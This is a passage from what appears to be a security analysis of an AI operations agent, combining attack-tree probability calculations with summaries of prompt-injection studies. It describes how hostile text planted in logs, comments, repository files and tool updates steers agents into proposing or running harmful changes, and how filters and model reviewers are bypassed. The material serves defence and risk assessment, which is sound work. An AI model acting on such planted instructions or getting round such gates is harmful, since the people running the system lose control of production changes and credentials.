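The last two questions are easy to confuse. Each of a system's twenty attack routes may be unlikely to succeed, even though the chance that at least one succeeds is high. The rules for probabilities also assume independence, meaning that the success of one leaf does not change the chance that another succeeds.

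Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, insist that a question be properly specified before anyone calculates, because otherwise the answer is ambiguous. The shop could ask how likely it is that at least one unauthorised production change will happen through the agent or its tools in the next year, with the present staff and controls, since "How likely is a bad change?" is too vague.

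Working upwards node by node is much quicker than listing every attack, but the two methods have to agree. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that they do if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Costs meet this condition because

$$x + \min(y, z) = \min(x+y,\; x+z).$$

The total is the same whether the attacker chooses the cheaper option before or after adding the cost of the other step. As Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out, the probability that at least one attack succeeds doesn't fit this scheme. The team can still calculate it node by node by subtracting the overlap at each OR node. If the leaves are independent, this gives the formula in the table.

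### Separating the proposal from the change

Without a commit gate, the agent's attack tree has six parallel branches under an OR node. The shop can change this with a propose-commit split, which lets the agent draft changes but not apply them. Bilal and colleagues define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, those it may use to write, and the gates it can't bypass.

Suppose the agent wants to raise the checkout service's limit on database connections from 100 to 400. Its credential can read the configuration but not write to it, so the agent submits a diff. The commit gate loads the current rules from a store that the agent can't edit and checks the diff against them. It then checks invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever else changes, such as that all services together never claim more connections than the database can handle. Next it confirms that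 an engineer with authority over checkout approved this exact diff. If all checks pass, the gate applies the change with its own credential, first to a few servers, and reverses it if errors rise. This trial is necessary because a correct final configuration can still cause disruption while it is being rolled out, as Bilal and colleagues note from experience with networks.

Defence nodes show what the gate does to the tree. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012), in *Attack–Defense Trees*, let an analyst attach a countermeasure to any attack and then attach an attack to the countermeasure. In their example of a data centre, attackers guess passwords from a dictionary, so the company requires strong passwords. Employees then write the strong passwords on notes, and the attacker looks for a note. For the shop, the commit gate is a countermeasure to harmful proposals, while policy tampering and approval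 bypass are the attacks on that countermeasure. A harmful proposal now reaches production only if one of those attacks also succeeds:

- Unauthorised change to the shop's production system (OR)
  - Identity compromise
  - Tool compromise
  - A harmful proposal passes the commit gate (AND)
    - Somebody or something steers the proposal (OR)
      - Interface abuse
      - Context manipulation
    - The gate fails to stop it (OR)
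      - Policy tampering
      - Approval bypass

There are still six minimal attacks, but four of them now have two leaves. As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs 6 days of work for interface abuse, 20 for identity compromise, 2 for context manipulation, 25 for tool compromise, 15 for policy tampering and 10 for approval bypass. The gate raises the least work needed for an attack from 2 days to 12, the total for context manipulation and approval bypass.

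The new tree assumes that identity compromise and tool compromise both bypass the gate. A thief can use a stolen credential to write to production directly, and a compromised tool can apply something other than the approved diff. This assumption is pessimistic for some thefts, because a thief with the agent's token can only submit proposals if no credential except the gate's can write to production. But many companies keep emergency credentials for engineers, and anyone who steals one can bypass the gate.

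Policy tampering and approval bypass also have a narrower role in the gated tree. In the tree without a gate, an unauthorised edit to the rules was enough to reach the root. The gated tree counts such an edit only when it lets a harmful proposal through, and it leaves out an honest, unsteered proposal that happens to skip approval. A team that wants to count every unauthorised rule change as a root event should also keep policy tampering directly under the root.

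The team will also want to know how much engineering time it would take to close the four paths that run through the gate. Suppose that fully closing interface abuse would take 3 weeks, context manipulation 8, policy tampering 2 and approval bypass 4. Blocking an AND node requires blocking only the child that takes less time, while blocking an OR node requires blocking every child. Working up the gated tree gives the smaller of $3+8$ and $2+4$, which is 6 weeks. If the team instead lists the four attacks separately and adds the quickest fix for each, it gets $2+3+2+4 = 11$ weeks. This is too high because it counts the policy tampering fix twice and includes the interface abuse fix, which isn't needed. Mauw and Oostdijk use this type of question as their example of a measure that fails the distribution condition, which means that two teams with the same attacks can get different answers if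 they draw the tree differently.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented too. Each is the chance that the branch's assumption fails at least once during the year in a way that affects the tree.

| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| Interface abuse | 0.05 |
| Identity compromise | 0.04 |
| Context manipulation | 0.30 |
| Tool compromise | 0.05 |
| Policy tampering | 0.02 |
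| Approval bypass | 0.05 |

Without a gate, the shop avoids an unauthorised change only if all six branches fail, so the probability at the root is

$$1-(0.95)(0.96)(0.70)(0.95)(0.98)(0.95) \approx 0.435.$$

With a gate, the probability that somebody or something steers a proposal is $1-(0.95)(0.70) = 0.335$. The probability that the gate fails is $1-(0.98)(0.95) = 0.069$. If these are independent, both happen with probability $0.335 \times 0.069 \approx 0.023$. Adding the two branches outside the gate gives

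$$1-(0.96)(0.95)(1-0.335 \times 0.069) \approx 0.109.$$

The gate also changes which single attack is most likely. Without the gate, it is context manipulation, with a probability of 0.30. With the gate, it is tool compromise, at 0.05, while context manipulation combined with approval bypass is at only 0.015.

Suppose the shop can do only one project this year. It could halve the probability of context manipulation to 0.15, perhaps by filtering what the agent reads, or halve the probability of identity compromise to 0.02. Without a gate, the first project reduces the total from 0.435 to 0.314 and the second only to 0.424, so the context project is much better. With a gate, the first project reduces the total from 0.109 to 0.100 and the second to 0.091, so the identity project is better. This is because the gate already stops most steered proposals but doesn't stop an attacker from using a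 stolen credential to avoid it.

A better option than either is for the shop to remove every credential that can write to production without going through the gate. Identity compromise then moves down the tree and becomes a third way to steer a proposal, alongside interface abuse and context manipulation. The total is then about 0.074, even though thefts are as common as before. This assumes that a thief who proposes a change can't also approve it with the same stolen session.

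A team that counts every rule change would keep policy tampering directly under the root, which would raise the original gated figure from 0.109 to about 0.121. The difference is small here, but it would grow if the rules were easier to edit.

### Leaves that two branches share

All these calculations treat the leaves as separate events. Real branches often share leaves, and then working upwards node by node can give a wrong answer. In a small example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, an AND node has two OR nodes below it. The first has leaves costing 3 and 2, and the second has the same leaf costing 2 and another costing 4. The usual rule adds the cheaper leaf from each side to get 4, but the attacker only has to carry out the shared leaf once, so the true cost is 2.

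The mistake can also point a defender at the wrong attack. Kordy and Wideł (2018), in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, describe a thief who wants money from a bank account. To take it online, the thief needs the victim's user name and password, and one fake website can obtain both at a cost of 70. Logging in and stealing the victim's phone bring the total to 140. The usual rule counts the website twice, which raises the total to 210. The cheapest attack then appears to be filming the victim's PIN and stealing the bank card, at 165, so a defender who trusted that result would watch the cash machine.

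Leaves with the same label can represent one event or several. In Kordy and Wideł's examples, cutting a building's power happens once and may help several parts of an attack, while going through a door happens twice, on the way in and on the way out. *Evil Twins* (Bossuat and Kordy, 2018) classifies repeated labels by this difference. The shop's analysts should decide which case applies to each repeated leaf before they calculate.

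Some calculations stay correct even when a shared leaf is counted twice. The skill an attacker needs for an AND node is the largest value among its children, and repeating a leaf doesn't change that. For costs, Kordy and Wideł run the calculation once for every combination of shared leaves the attacker might use. In the bank example, they first treat the fake website as free and add its cost once at the end, which gives 140. They then treat it as impossible, which gives 165, and take the smaller result. Each additional shared leaf can double the number of runs.

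Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every tree. Their own method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, which tests the leaves one at a time and never tests the same leaf twice on a path. These diagrams can be enormous in the worst case but are usually compact in practice. The shop's tree is small enough for either method.

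With probabilities, the direction of the error depends on the type of node. Suppose a false reading on the database dashboard has a probability of 0.10 and appears under both children of a node. The usual rule gives 0.19 for an OR node, which is too high, and 0.01 for an AND node, which is a tenth of the correct value. The second error is more dangerous for the shop because the commit gate's protection comes from an AND node.

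### When the approver reads the same evidence

In a realistic case, the agent reads the dashboard and decides that the connection limit is too low, and the engineer opens the same dashboard before approving the change. If an attacker has falsified the reading, the diff will look sensible to both. The engineer's check is then barely independent of the agent's, even though the records show two separate decisions.

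For dependent events, the AND rule needs a conditional probability, meaning the chance that the gate fails *given* that somebody or something has steered the proposal:

$$P(\text{steered and gate fails}) = P(\text{steered}) \times P(\text{gate fails} \mid \text{steered}).$$

Suppose that approval fails with probability 0.40 once a proposal has been steered, instead of 0.05. The gate then fails with probability $1-(0.98)(0.60) = 0.412$, and the total becomes

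$$1-(0.96)(0.95)(1-0.335 \times 0.412) \approx 0.214.$$

The gate still halves the risk, but the remaining risk is almost twice the figure calculated by assuming independence. The choice between the two projects also changes again.

| Project | No gate | Gate, independent approver | Gate, approver reads the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.109 | 0.214 |
| Halve context manipulation | 0.314 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
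| Halve identity compromise | 0.424 | 0.091 | 0.197 |

Context manipulation is again the better target, so the shop can't stop worrying about what the agent reads just because it has a commit gate. It first has to find out whether its approvers have independent evidence, such as the database's own counters.

Kordy and Wideł describe shared leaves as the strongest form of dependence and leave weaker forms unresolved. Their example of a weaker form is that a password is easier to guess for someone who knows the victim. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer address such cases by combining attack–defence trees with Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one event depends on others. The shop could enter its 0.40 in such a network, but it would still need a source for the number.

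### What the numbers can support

The most useful result of the example is that, with the other values fixed, the two projects are equally good when approval fails about 12% of the time after steering. The shop should work on credentials if the failure rate is lower than that and on context if it is higher. It only needs to know which side of 12% the rate is on, which it could learn from a trial in which engineers review a mixture of sound and falsified proposals. Tests of commit checks can inform the policy side of the gate in the same way.

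A team can also vary one uncertain value and see how much the total changes. If context manipulation could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60, the total without a gate runs from 0.274 to 0.677. With a gate and an independent approver, it runs only from 0.097 to 0.127, so a better estimate of context manipulation would change the total little. If the approver reads the same evidence, the total runs from 0.142 to 0.321.

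Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*, did a larger test of this sort on a method that infers where an intruder is heading. They state that the defender assigns the costs rather than measuring them. They tried 66 ways of weighting the factors used to rank possible targets. In a single building, the method kept identifying the same target as long as a place's strategic value got at least 20% of the weight. In a complex of several buildings, this required at least 50%. Further experiments showed that the results were sensitive to the strategic values themselves, which are also the defender's judgements. A ranking can therefore stay the same under many different weights and still depend on how the defender judged strategic value.

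Analysts sometimes replace single guesses with fuzzy numbers, which are ranges in which some values count as more plausible than others. These ranges show uncertainty that a single guess hides, but *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) shows that shared leaves complicate this calculation too. The usual way of adding fuzzy numbers treats them as independent even when both come from the same leaf, so the decision-diagram method used for exact values doesn't work for fuzzy ones. Analysts can also use broad categories, such as the Low, Moderate and High scores in MATRA, a method for assessing LLM systems. These avoid false precision, but a team still has to decide how two Moderate steps combine.

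The calculation changes one branch and holds the others constant, so 0.109 is not a forecast. Attackers respond to defences, and one who finds that the gate stops steered proposals may put more effort into stealing credentials, which could raise the probability of identity compromise above 0.04.

Test results don't solve this problem on their own, because a test usually measures success per attempt and the tree needs a probability per year. If an injection works in 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one works in a year is about 0.31 with 12 attempts and about 0.95 with 100. The shop can measure the 3% in a laboratory, but the number of attempts depends on who decides to attack it.

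## Experiments on interface abuse and context manipulation

Interface abuse and context manipulation both work through language, so researchers can test them by putting hostile text where an agent will read it and recording what the agent proposes or does. Success rates in these tests range from zero to 100%, depending on where the attacker could write, which model read the text and what the researchers counted as a success.

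### False evidence in the logs

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the shop's situation. The researchers attacked AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which investigate an incident by reading telemetry and then recommend or apply a repair. The attacker is an ordinary visitor to a public website who has no access to the company's internal systems and doesn't know which agent or model the company uses.

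A visitor who can't edit an application's logs can still add text to them by sending requests that fail. A well-built application records details of each failed request, such as the page address or user name, to help engineers find the cause, and the sender controls those details. For example, if he asks to follow a user who doesn't exist, the application may log an error that repeats the invented name exactly. In one run against a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the attacker's text. A burst of failed requests can also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a real fault.

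The agent treats these entries as evidence because the application's own logging code wrote them. A genuine time stamp and error message surround the attacker's words. The planted text offers a false explanation of the errors and a matching repair, so an agent that accepts it still appears to be doing its job. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a log has no legitimate reason to contain repair advice, but the agents usually followed it. The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server.

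The researchers tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs realistic cloud systems for agents to maintain. The attacker tried to get the agent to propose one of three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged the match, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

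The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average. The rate was 97% on the social network but 82% on a hotel-booking system, where the attacker's text reached the telemetry only inside URLs and the encoding garbled it. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Those versions date from August 2024 and April 2025, so the average is a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

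A successful trial ended with a proposal, so in the shop's gated tree the attack would reach only the node for a steered proposal. The experiment didn't measure how often an engineer would approve the change.

### Filters that look for hostile text

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten cruder, stock injection phrases, three times each, in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker. None worked, and in more than half of the runs the agent identified the log entries as malicious. The researchers think this is because developers have trained models to resist such commands.

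Prompt filters, which scan text for injections before the model acts on it, did much worse against the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, an academic filter, flagged 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless entries, so an operator who saw no false alarms might have thought the filters were working.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found the same weakness with different attacks. The study placed 32 hostile texts in realistic cloud logs and ran several filters over them. Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each caught one text, and Google's caught none. The filters recognised the same texts without the surrounding log formatting. A filter that performs well on isolated examples can therefore fail on the logs an operations agent reads.

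Neither experiment used attackers who adjusted their text to get past a particular filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested such adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model break its own rules. The attacks repeatedly revised a text based on the system's responses. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

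| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan the text with a separate classifier | Above 90% for each |
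| PIGuard | Scans the text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The difference comes from the attacker's effort, so a low score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a defence is strong.

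The adaptive figures come from attacks found by searches with plenty of computing power, and the search against the filters could also use the filter's confidence score. A stranger who writes to the shop's logs normally gets no such feedback. The table therefore shows what a well-equipped attacker can eventually find, and it greatly overstates the chance that a single planted log entry will work. On a selected set of scenarios, the more than 500 people who took part in a competition collectively broke every defence, compared with 69% for the automated search.

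Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The shop can install one and lower its estimate for careless attackers, but it shouldn't mark any leaf under context manipulation as impossible.

### Replacing strangers' text with labels

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, removes the parts of a log entry that strangers could have written and leaves the rest in place. It doesn't try to judge whether the text is hostile.

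Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends requests containing a harmless marker through every input that a crawler or the development team can find. The defender then searches the telemetry for the marker to see where outsiders can write text. For each kind of free-form log entry, a language model drafts a pattern that separates outsiders' text from text the application generates. Software tests each pattern on varied examples, and the researchers recommend that a person check it too.

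Once the agent is running, the shield intercepts telemetry on its way to the agent and swaps each untrusted value for a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many of the errors, although it can't read what that user typed. Engineers keep the original logs.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded. They didn't try attacks designed to defeat the shield, a serious omission given the results of Nasr and colleagues. But better wording would help an attacker less against the shield than against a filter, because the shield removes the text whatever it contains. The attacker would have to find an input the defender missed, or write text that stops the pattern from matching. The defender has the advantage in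 that search because he can read the source code.

To measure how much the shield hindered normal work, the researchers gave an agent 12 maintenance tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs without the shield and 17 with it. A difference of one run could easily be chance, but the test could hardly have revealed a large drop in performance. The agent failed five of the tasks every time without the shield, so the shield couldn't make those results worse. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrongly set network port, and neither requires the agent to know what a customer typed.

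Some of the shop's faults will be caused by text that the shield replaces with a label. For example, if an unusual character in a delivery address crashes the checkout page, the agent can report which field was involved, but an engineer will have to open the original log to find the character.

The shield also covers only telemetry. A complaint ticket is almost entirely a stranger's words, and the agent can't handle the complaint if the shop removes them. Bilal and colleagues suggest that agents treat tickets as leads and propose a change only after independent operational evidence confirms them.

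### Differences between models

Shah compared eight models in the role of a cloud debugging assistant. The attacker could influence logs, error reports and similar records, but had no cloud permissions. Shah tested each model on 32 hostile texts, five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials per model per set. The test system intercepted every command that could have changed something. A trial counted as a hijack if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

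The table shows results for five of the models when their instructions allowed them to investigate and fix problems. The last column comes from 50 trials per model with harmless logs.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
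| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The middle column matters most for the shop because the root of its attack tree includes any unauthorised change, whether the idea came from the attacker or the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the attacker's command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. It issued none after harmless logs, which suggests that the hostile text influenced it even though it didn't obey. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with hostile ones. Some of the harmless logs described completed repairs, to test whether a model would repeat them. In the shop's tree, the threat source for such a mistake is model error.

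When the instructions told the models to investigate and report without fixing anything, the hijack rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for the others. This instruction is therefore worth including, but removing write tools is safer because the limit no longer depends on the model. Shah also recommends restricting the tools. His agents could run arbitrary commands, so the figures are probably too high for an agent with a few narrow tools. He also used simple text patterns that he hadn't validated to classify commands as dangerous.

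The agent's task matters as well as the model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model, as an assistant to security analysts, with 200 logs per condition. Text planted in the logs influenced its summaries much more than its classifications or recommended repairs. An engineer at the shop's commit gate who relies on the agent's summary of the incident may therefore be reading the most easily manipulated part of its output, even when the proposed diff is sound.

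### Who starts the agent and what it reads

A log entry reaches the agent without a request from anyone, but on a platform where people can summon an agent, the designer has to deal separately with who may start it and whose text it then reads. *Comment and Control* studied this on GitHub, a site where software teams keep their code in repositories. GitHub's automated workflows run in response to events in a repository, such as a comment on a bug report. Some of these workflows start an agent with access to the project's credentials. The attacker in the study is a member of the public with no role in the project.

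In some workflows, an attacker can start the agent by posting a comment. The first failure is then at the interface, which lets a stranger give orders to a privileged program. Other workflows let only a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, start the agent. This closes the direct route, but the maintainer may ask the agent to look at a report that a stranger wrote. The platform has verified the maintainer's identity and right to make the request, but nobody has verified the authority of the people whose words the agent will read. The agent may also receive text that the maintainer never saw, either because the page didn't display it or because its author changed it after the maintainer looked.

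The gap is easy to express with the permission set $R$. Let $P(a)$ be the systems that person $a$ may change, and let $A$ be everyone whose text is in the agent's context, including the person who made the request. A check on that person confirms only that the target $t$ is in $P(\text{requester})$. The rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied its information is much stricter:

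$$t \in \bigcap_{a \in A} P(a).$$

The shop's customers aren't allowed to change anything in production, so a single customer comment in the context makes the intersection empty. Under this rule, the agent would lose all its write tools for that run. The shop needs the agent to draft repairs from customers' complaints, so it has to rely on the commit gate to control what happens to the drafts.

The researchers built a program that looks for hijackable workflows. It checks whether an outsider's action can start the agent, traces which of the outsider's words reach the model, and tests which tools the agent can actually use. It then generates hostile text and revises it after each failed attempt. They ran it on private copies of the workflows with fake secrets, so no real project was at risk.

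The program could hijack 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows, or 3.7%. Some of these workflows don't include an agent, and the paper doesn't give the number that do, so 3.7% isn't the share of agents that are vulnerable. The program also hijacked eight of 9,154 templates for n8n, a tool for automating business tasks.

In one comparison, the researchers tried nine combinations of workflow and model, with up to ten rounds of revision. The program succeeded with one combination when it had to guess what would start the agent, and with eight when the researchers supplied the starting condition and nothing else. Keeping the condition secret would be a weak defence, since an attacker can read the workflow file of a public project. Restricting the agent to authorised people is effective if the team also controls what the agent reads and can do.

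Credential theft was the most common harm. This complicates the shop's calculations because the gated tree treats context manipulation and identity compromise as independent. An attacker who uses planted text to obtain a credential moves from the branch that the gate covers to the one that it doesn't. If one in ten successful manipulations also leaked a credential that can write to production, the probability at the root would rise from 0.109 to about 0.135, using the invented values from the worked example.

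*Comment and Control* recommends that teams give the agent only the credentials its task requires and limit where its output can go. Many of the paper's example workflows already contained warnings that marked outside text as untrusted, and some restricted the agent's commands. Nothing enforced the warnings, and the restrictions sometimes allowed other commands with the same effect as the blocked ones.

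### Text that gains authority on the way

Warnings and labels work only if they stay attached to the text. *When Context Gets Root* examined what happens when they don't. An agent's harness, the program that assembles the model's context and runs its tool calls, labels each piece of text by source. The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's request, then tool results, including file contents. Developers train models to follow the higher levels and to distrust instructions in the lowest.

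A harness can lose track of where text came from when it moves the text from one context to another. If an agent reads a file and passes a task from it to a helper agent, the harness may present the task to the helper as a user's request. Whoever wrote the file then has the user's authority, even though every component worked as designed. The same can happen with saved goals and scheduled tasks.

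The researchers tested six coding agents, each with a different model, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These models are newer than those in the log experiments. The attacker controlled files in a repository and pursued 13 harmful goals, with up to ten attempts at each. Three existing injection methods, which left the text at its original level, achieved none of the goals on three agents, and their best result was seven goals on one agent. When the harness raised the text to the level of a user's request, the attack achieved all 13 goals on all six agents.

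"All 13" means at least one success per goal within the ten attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% to 100% across the agents. Even at 31.7%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time, so reliability can differ widely even when every goal has at least one success.

Three of the agents can use an automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action. None of the existing methods succeeded with the reviewer on, but two of these agents had already resisted them without it, so the reviewer's only measurable contribution was to block the one attack that had worked on the third. When the harness had given the text more authority, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all three agents despite the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer correctly classed an action as high risk but allowed it because the conversation appeared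 to show that the user had approved it.

This is an extreme case of the approver reading the same evidence as the agent. The reviewer was a separate model, but it relied on the same false label, so its check wasn't independent. The shop's incident agent could create the same problem if it handed part of an investigation to a specialist database agent. A commit gate should therefore look up approvals in a record that no agent can write to, and never infer them from a conversation. The harness should also keep the original source's label on any text it passes along.

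### Turning test results into leaf values

A success rate belongs on the node that the experiment actually reached, which varies from study to study.

| Experiment | Where the attacker could write | What counted as success | Place in the shop's gated tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Requests to a public website | The agent proposed the attacker's repair | Context manipulation |
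| Shah | Cloud logs and reports | The agent issued the planted command, which the test system intercepted | Context manipulation |
| *Comment and Control* | Comments and other public contributions | The agent leaked a secret or took another unauthorised action in a private copy | Interface abuse or context manipulation, often leading to a stolen credential |
| *When Context Gets Root* | Files in a repository | The harmful action ran | Context manipulation, plus a failed review where the agent had a reviewer |

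These results justify marking the leaves as possible for any agent with similar access, but they are rates per attempt, not the yearly probabilities the tree needs. The rates also vary too much to copy from one deployment to another. Changing the application moved the rate by 15 percentage points in the telemetry experiment, and changing the model moved it by 86 points in Shah's.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none of the planted commands in 160 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to 2.3%. The true uncertainty is larger because the trials repeated the same 32 texts, and a real attacker would write new ones.

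The shop can get a more relevant rate by testing its own agent with its own tools and logs in an isolated copy of the system. Bilal and colleagues warn that tests with only clean, authoritative incident descriptions are likely to overstate how much autonomy is safe. They want benchmarks to include incorrect tickets and outdated runbooks, which would also show how often the agent makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

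## Experiments on tools, policy checks and approvals

Planted text can make the agent propose a harmful change, but a tool still has to make the change, and a rule or an engineer may stop it first. Researchers have tested tools, rules and commit checks separately. An ordinary program that enforces a rule returns the same result each time for the same input, so tests of it often give clearer results than tests of models. It is harder to test whether the rule covers every situation that matters.

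### Attack tools and the models that call them

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents cope when an attacker runs one of their MCP servers. They started with 304 working tools from a public platform and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. Some had misleading names or descriptions. Others asked for information the task didn't require, or returned hostile instructions along with their results. They combined these tools with 65 ordinary tasks to make 2,000 attack cases. They ran the tools instead of simulating them, then inspected the agent's workspace to see whether each attack had worked.

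The attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average across ten older models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows four of the twelve attack types.

| What the attack tool did | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an instruction in its description | 20% | 49% | 3% |
| Asked for information that the task didn't need | 77% | 99% | 95% |
| Returned an instruction that claimed to come from the user | 46% | 0.3% | 92% |
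| Returned a false error with an instruction | 39% | 1% | 65% |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a tool's response but followed about half of those in a tool's description, possibly because the test software put descriptions into the system prompt alongside the developer's instructions. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, so a team that changes its model should repeat its tests on both kinds of text.

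Supplying unnecessary information doesn't by itself reach the root of the shop's attack tree. The nine attack types that don't rely on requests for such information succeeded about 35% of the time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because the attacks, like user tasks, depend on the model using tools well. Their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest attack rate (61%) and completed the most user tasks (86%), but GPT-5 completed 84% of tasks with a below-average attack rate of 37%.

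The researchers also tried a defence, a small model trained to spot risky tool interactions. It lowered the average attack rate from 40% to 29%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 57% to 49%. For GPT-5, the attack rate fell by only 4 percentage points, while the share of completed tasks fell by 14 points.

### A tool that changes after its review

Most of these attacks have to influence the model, but a malicious tool update does not. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a harmless tool passes review and its author later releases a version that adds a hidden function, as attackers have already done with ordinary software packages.

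The new version keeps the tool's name, description and parameters, and it still returns the correct result to the model. The extra function runs inside the tool's own process, with that process's permissions, and nothing about it reaches the model. Rereading the description or checking its pinned hash will therefore not reveal the extra function.

The researchers tested seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with a tool that tidied up text. They then updated the tool so that it also tried to copy out a fake credential, place an order through a test service or overwrite a file. In the main experiment, the hidden action succeeded in all 2,100 tasks, and the user received the correct text in 99.6% of them. When the update instead added an instruction to the tool's description, the attack succeeded in only 20% of tasks, because it depended on the model following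 the instruction.

For the experiment, the researchers added a code review at installation. The review blocked the malicious code in all 105 rounds in which it arrived as a new tool. The same code ran when it arrived as an update, because the review covered only installation. Some of the agent programs ask the user to confirm each tool call, but the confirmation gives the user no information about the code behind the call.

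The 100% success rate applies to cases where the attacker already controls the tool's releases and the user installs the update. Most of the uncertainty in the shop's leaf "An update replaces a tool that the shop had approved" is about how often those two things happen.

Kan and colleagues then tested several ways to check an update. Two involve obfuscated code, which its author has deliberately made hard to read. Honest companies also obfuscate code to protect their work.

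| Check | Malicious updates | Legitimate updates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on how much the file may change | Blocked 3 of 3 | Blocked 22 of 40 |
| Loose limit on how much the file may change | Blocked 1 of 3 | Blocked none of 40 |
| Review by a language model, readable code | Rejected 98% | Rejected none of 100 |
| Review by a language model, obfuscated code | Rejected 7% | Rejected 7 of 100, undecided on 2 |
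| Trial run in an isolated environment | Raised an alarm in 30 of 30 runs | Raised no alarm in 30 runs |

Measuring the size of a change is a poor way to detect a hidden function, which can be smaller than a legitimate new feature. The trial run did best, even with obfuscated code, but it can detect only what the tool does during the trial. In a separate test, an update that behaved differently in the isolated environment passed the trial and then ran its hidden function during normal use. Longer trials took about 113 seconds each, compared with 18 for a code review. The researchers count this as a drawback, but two minutes per update is a short delay for a company with a dozen tools.

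They recommend approving a specific version of the code and its dependencies, so that any change cancels the approval. A hash can enforce this, but it shows only which code is running, not whether the code is safe. The shop should therefore also limit what each tool can do. It can require readable code for any tool that writes to production and keep production credentials away from the rest. Tools on somebody else's server are harder to handle because the shop can't hash code it doesn't have.

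### Taking away unnecessary access

Goel (2026) ran a small test of such limits in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. The agent used GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a software pipeline. Goel ran four synthetic scenarios ten times each, first without a defence and then with one.

| Unsafe behaviour | Defence | Without defence | With defence |
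|---|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands when the task needed only files | Shorter list of tools | 40% | 0% |
| Following instructions planted in a repository | Content filter | 90% | 50% |
| Reading secrets stored in the agent's environment | Removal of the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Running a pipeline script that sent out secrets | Policy check on the script | 100% | 0% |

With ten runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, so the exact figures mean little. The content filter was clearly the weakest defence. Goel explains that hostile instructions are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones when they appear in material the agent needs for its task. However the agent interprets a text, it can't leak a secret it can't access. The shorter list of tools may have made the agent less able to complete its tasks. It completed six of ten with the shorter list and seven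 without it, though that difference could be chance.

Goel also warns that a pipeline can give an agent more power than its own permissions do. The shop might run its agent in a container with no production credentials but let it start the release pipeline. The pipeline has those credentials, so the agent can still change production. An analyst who looks only at the agent's role will miss this route.

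### Allowing a tool and authorising a call

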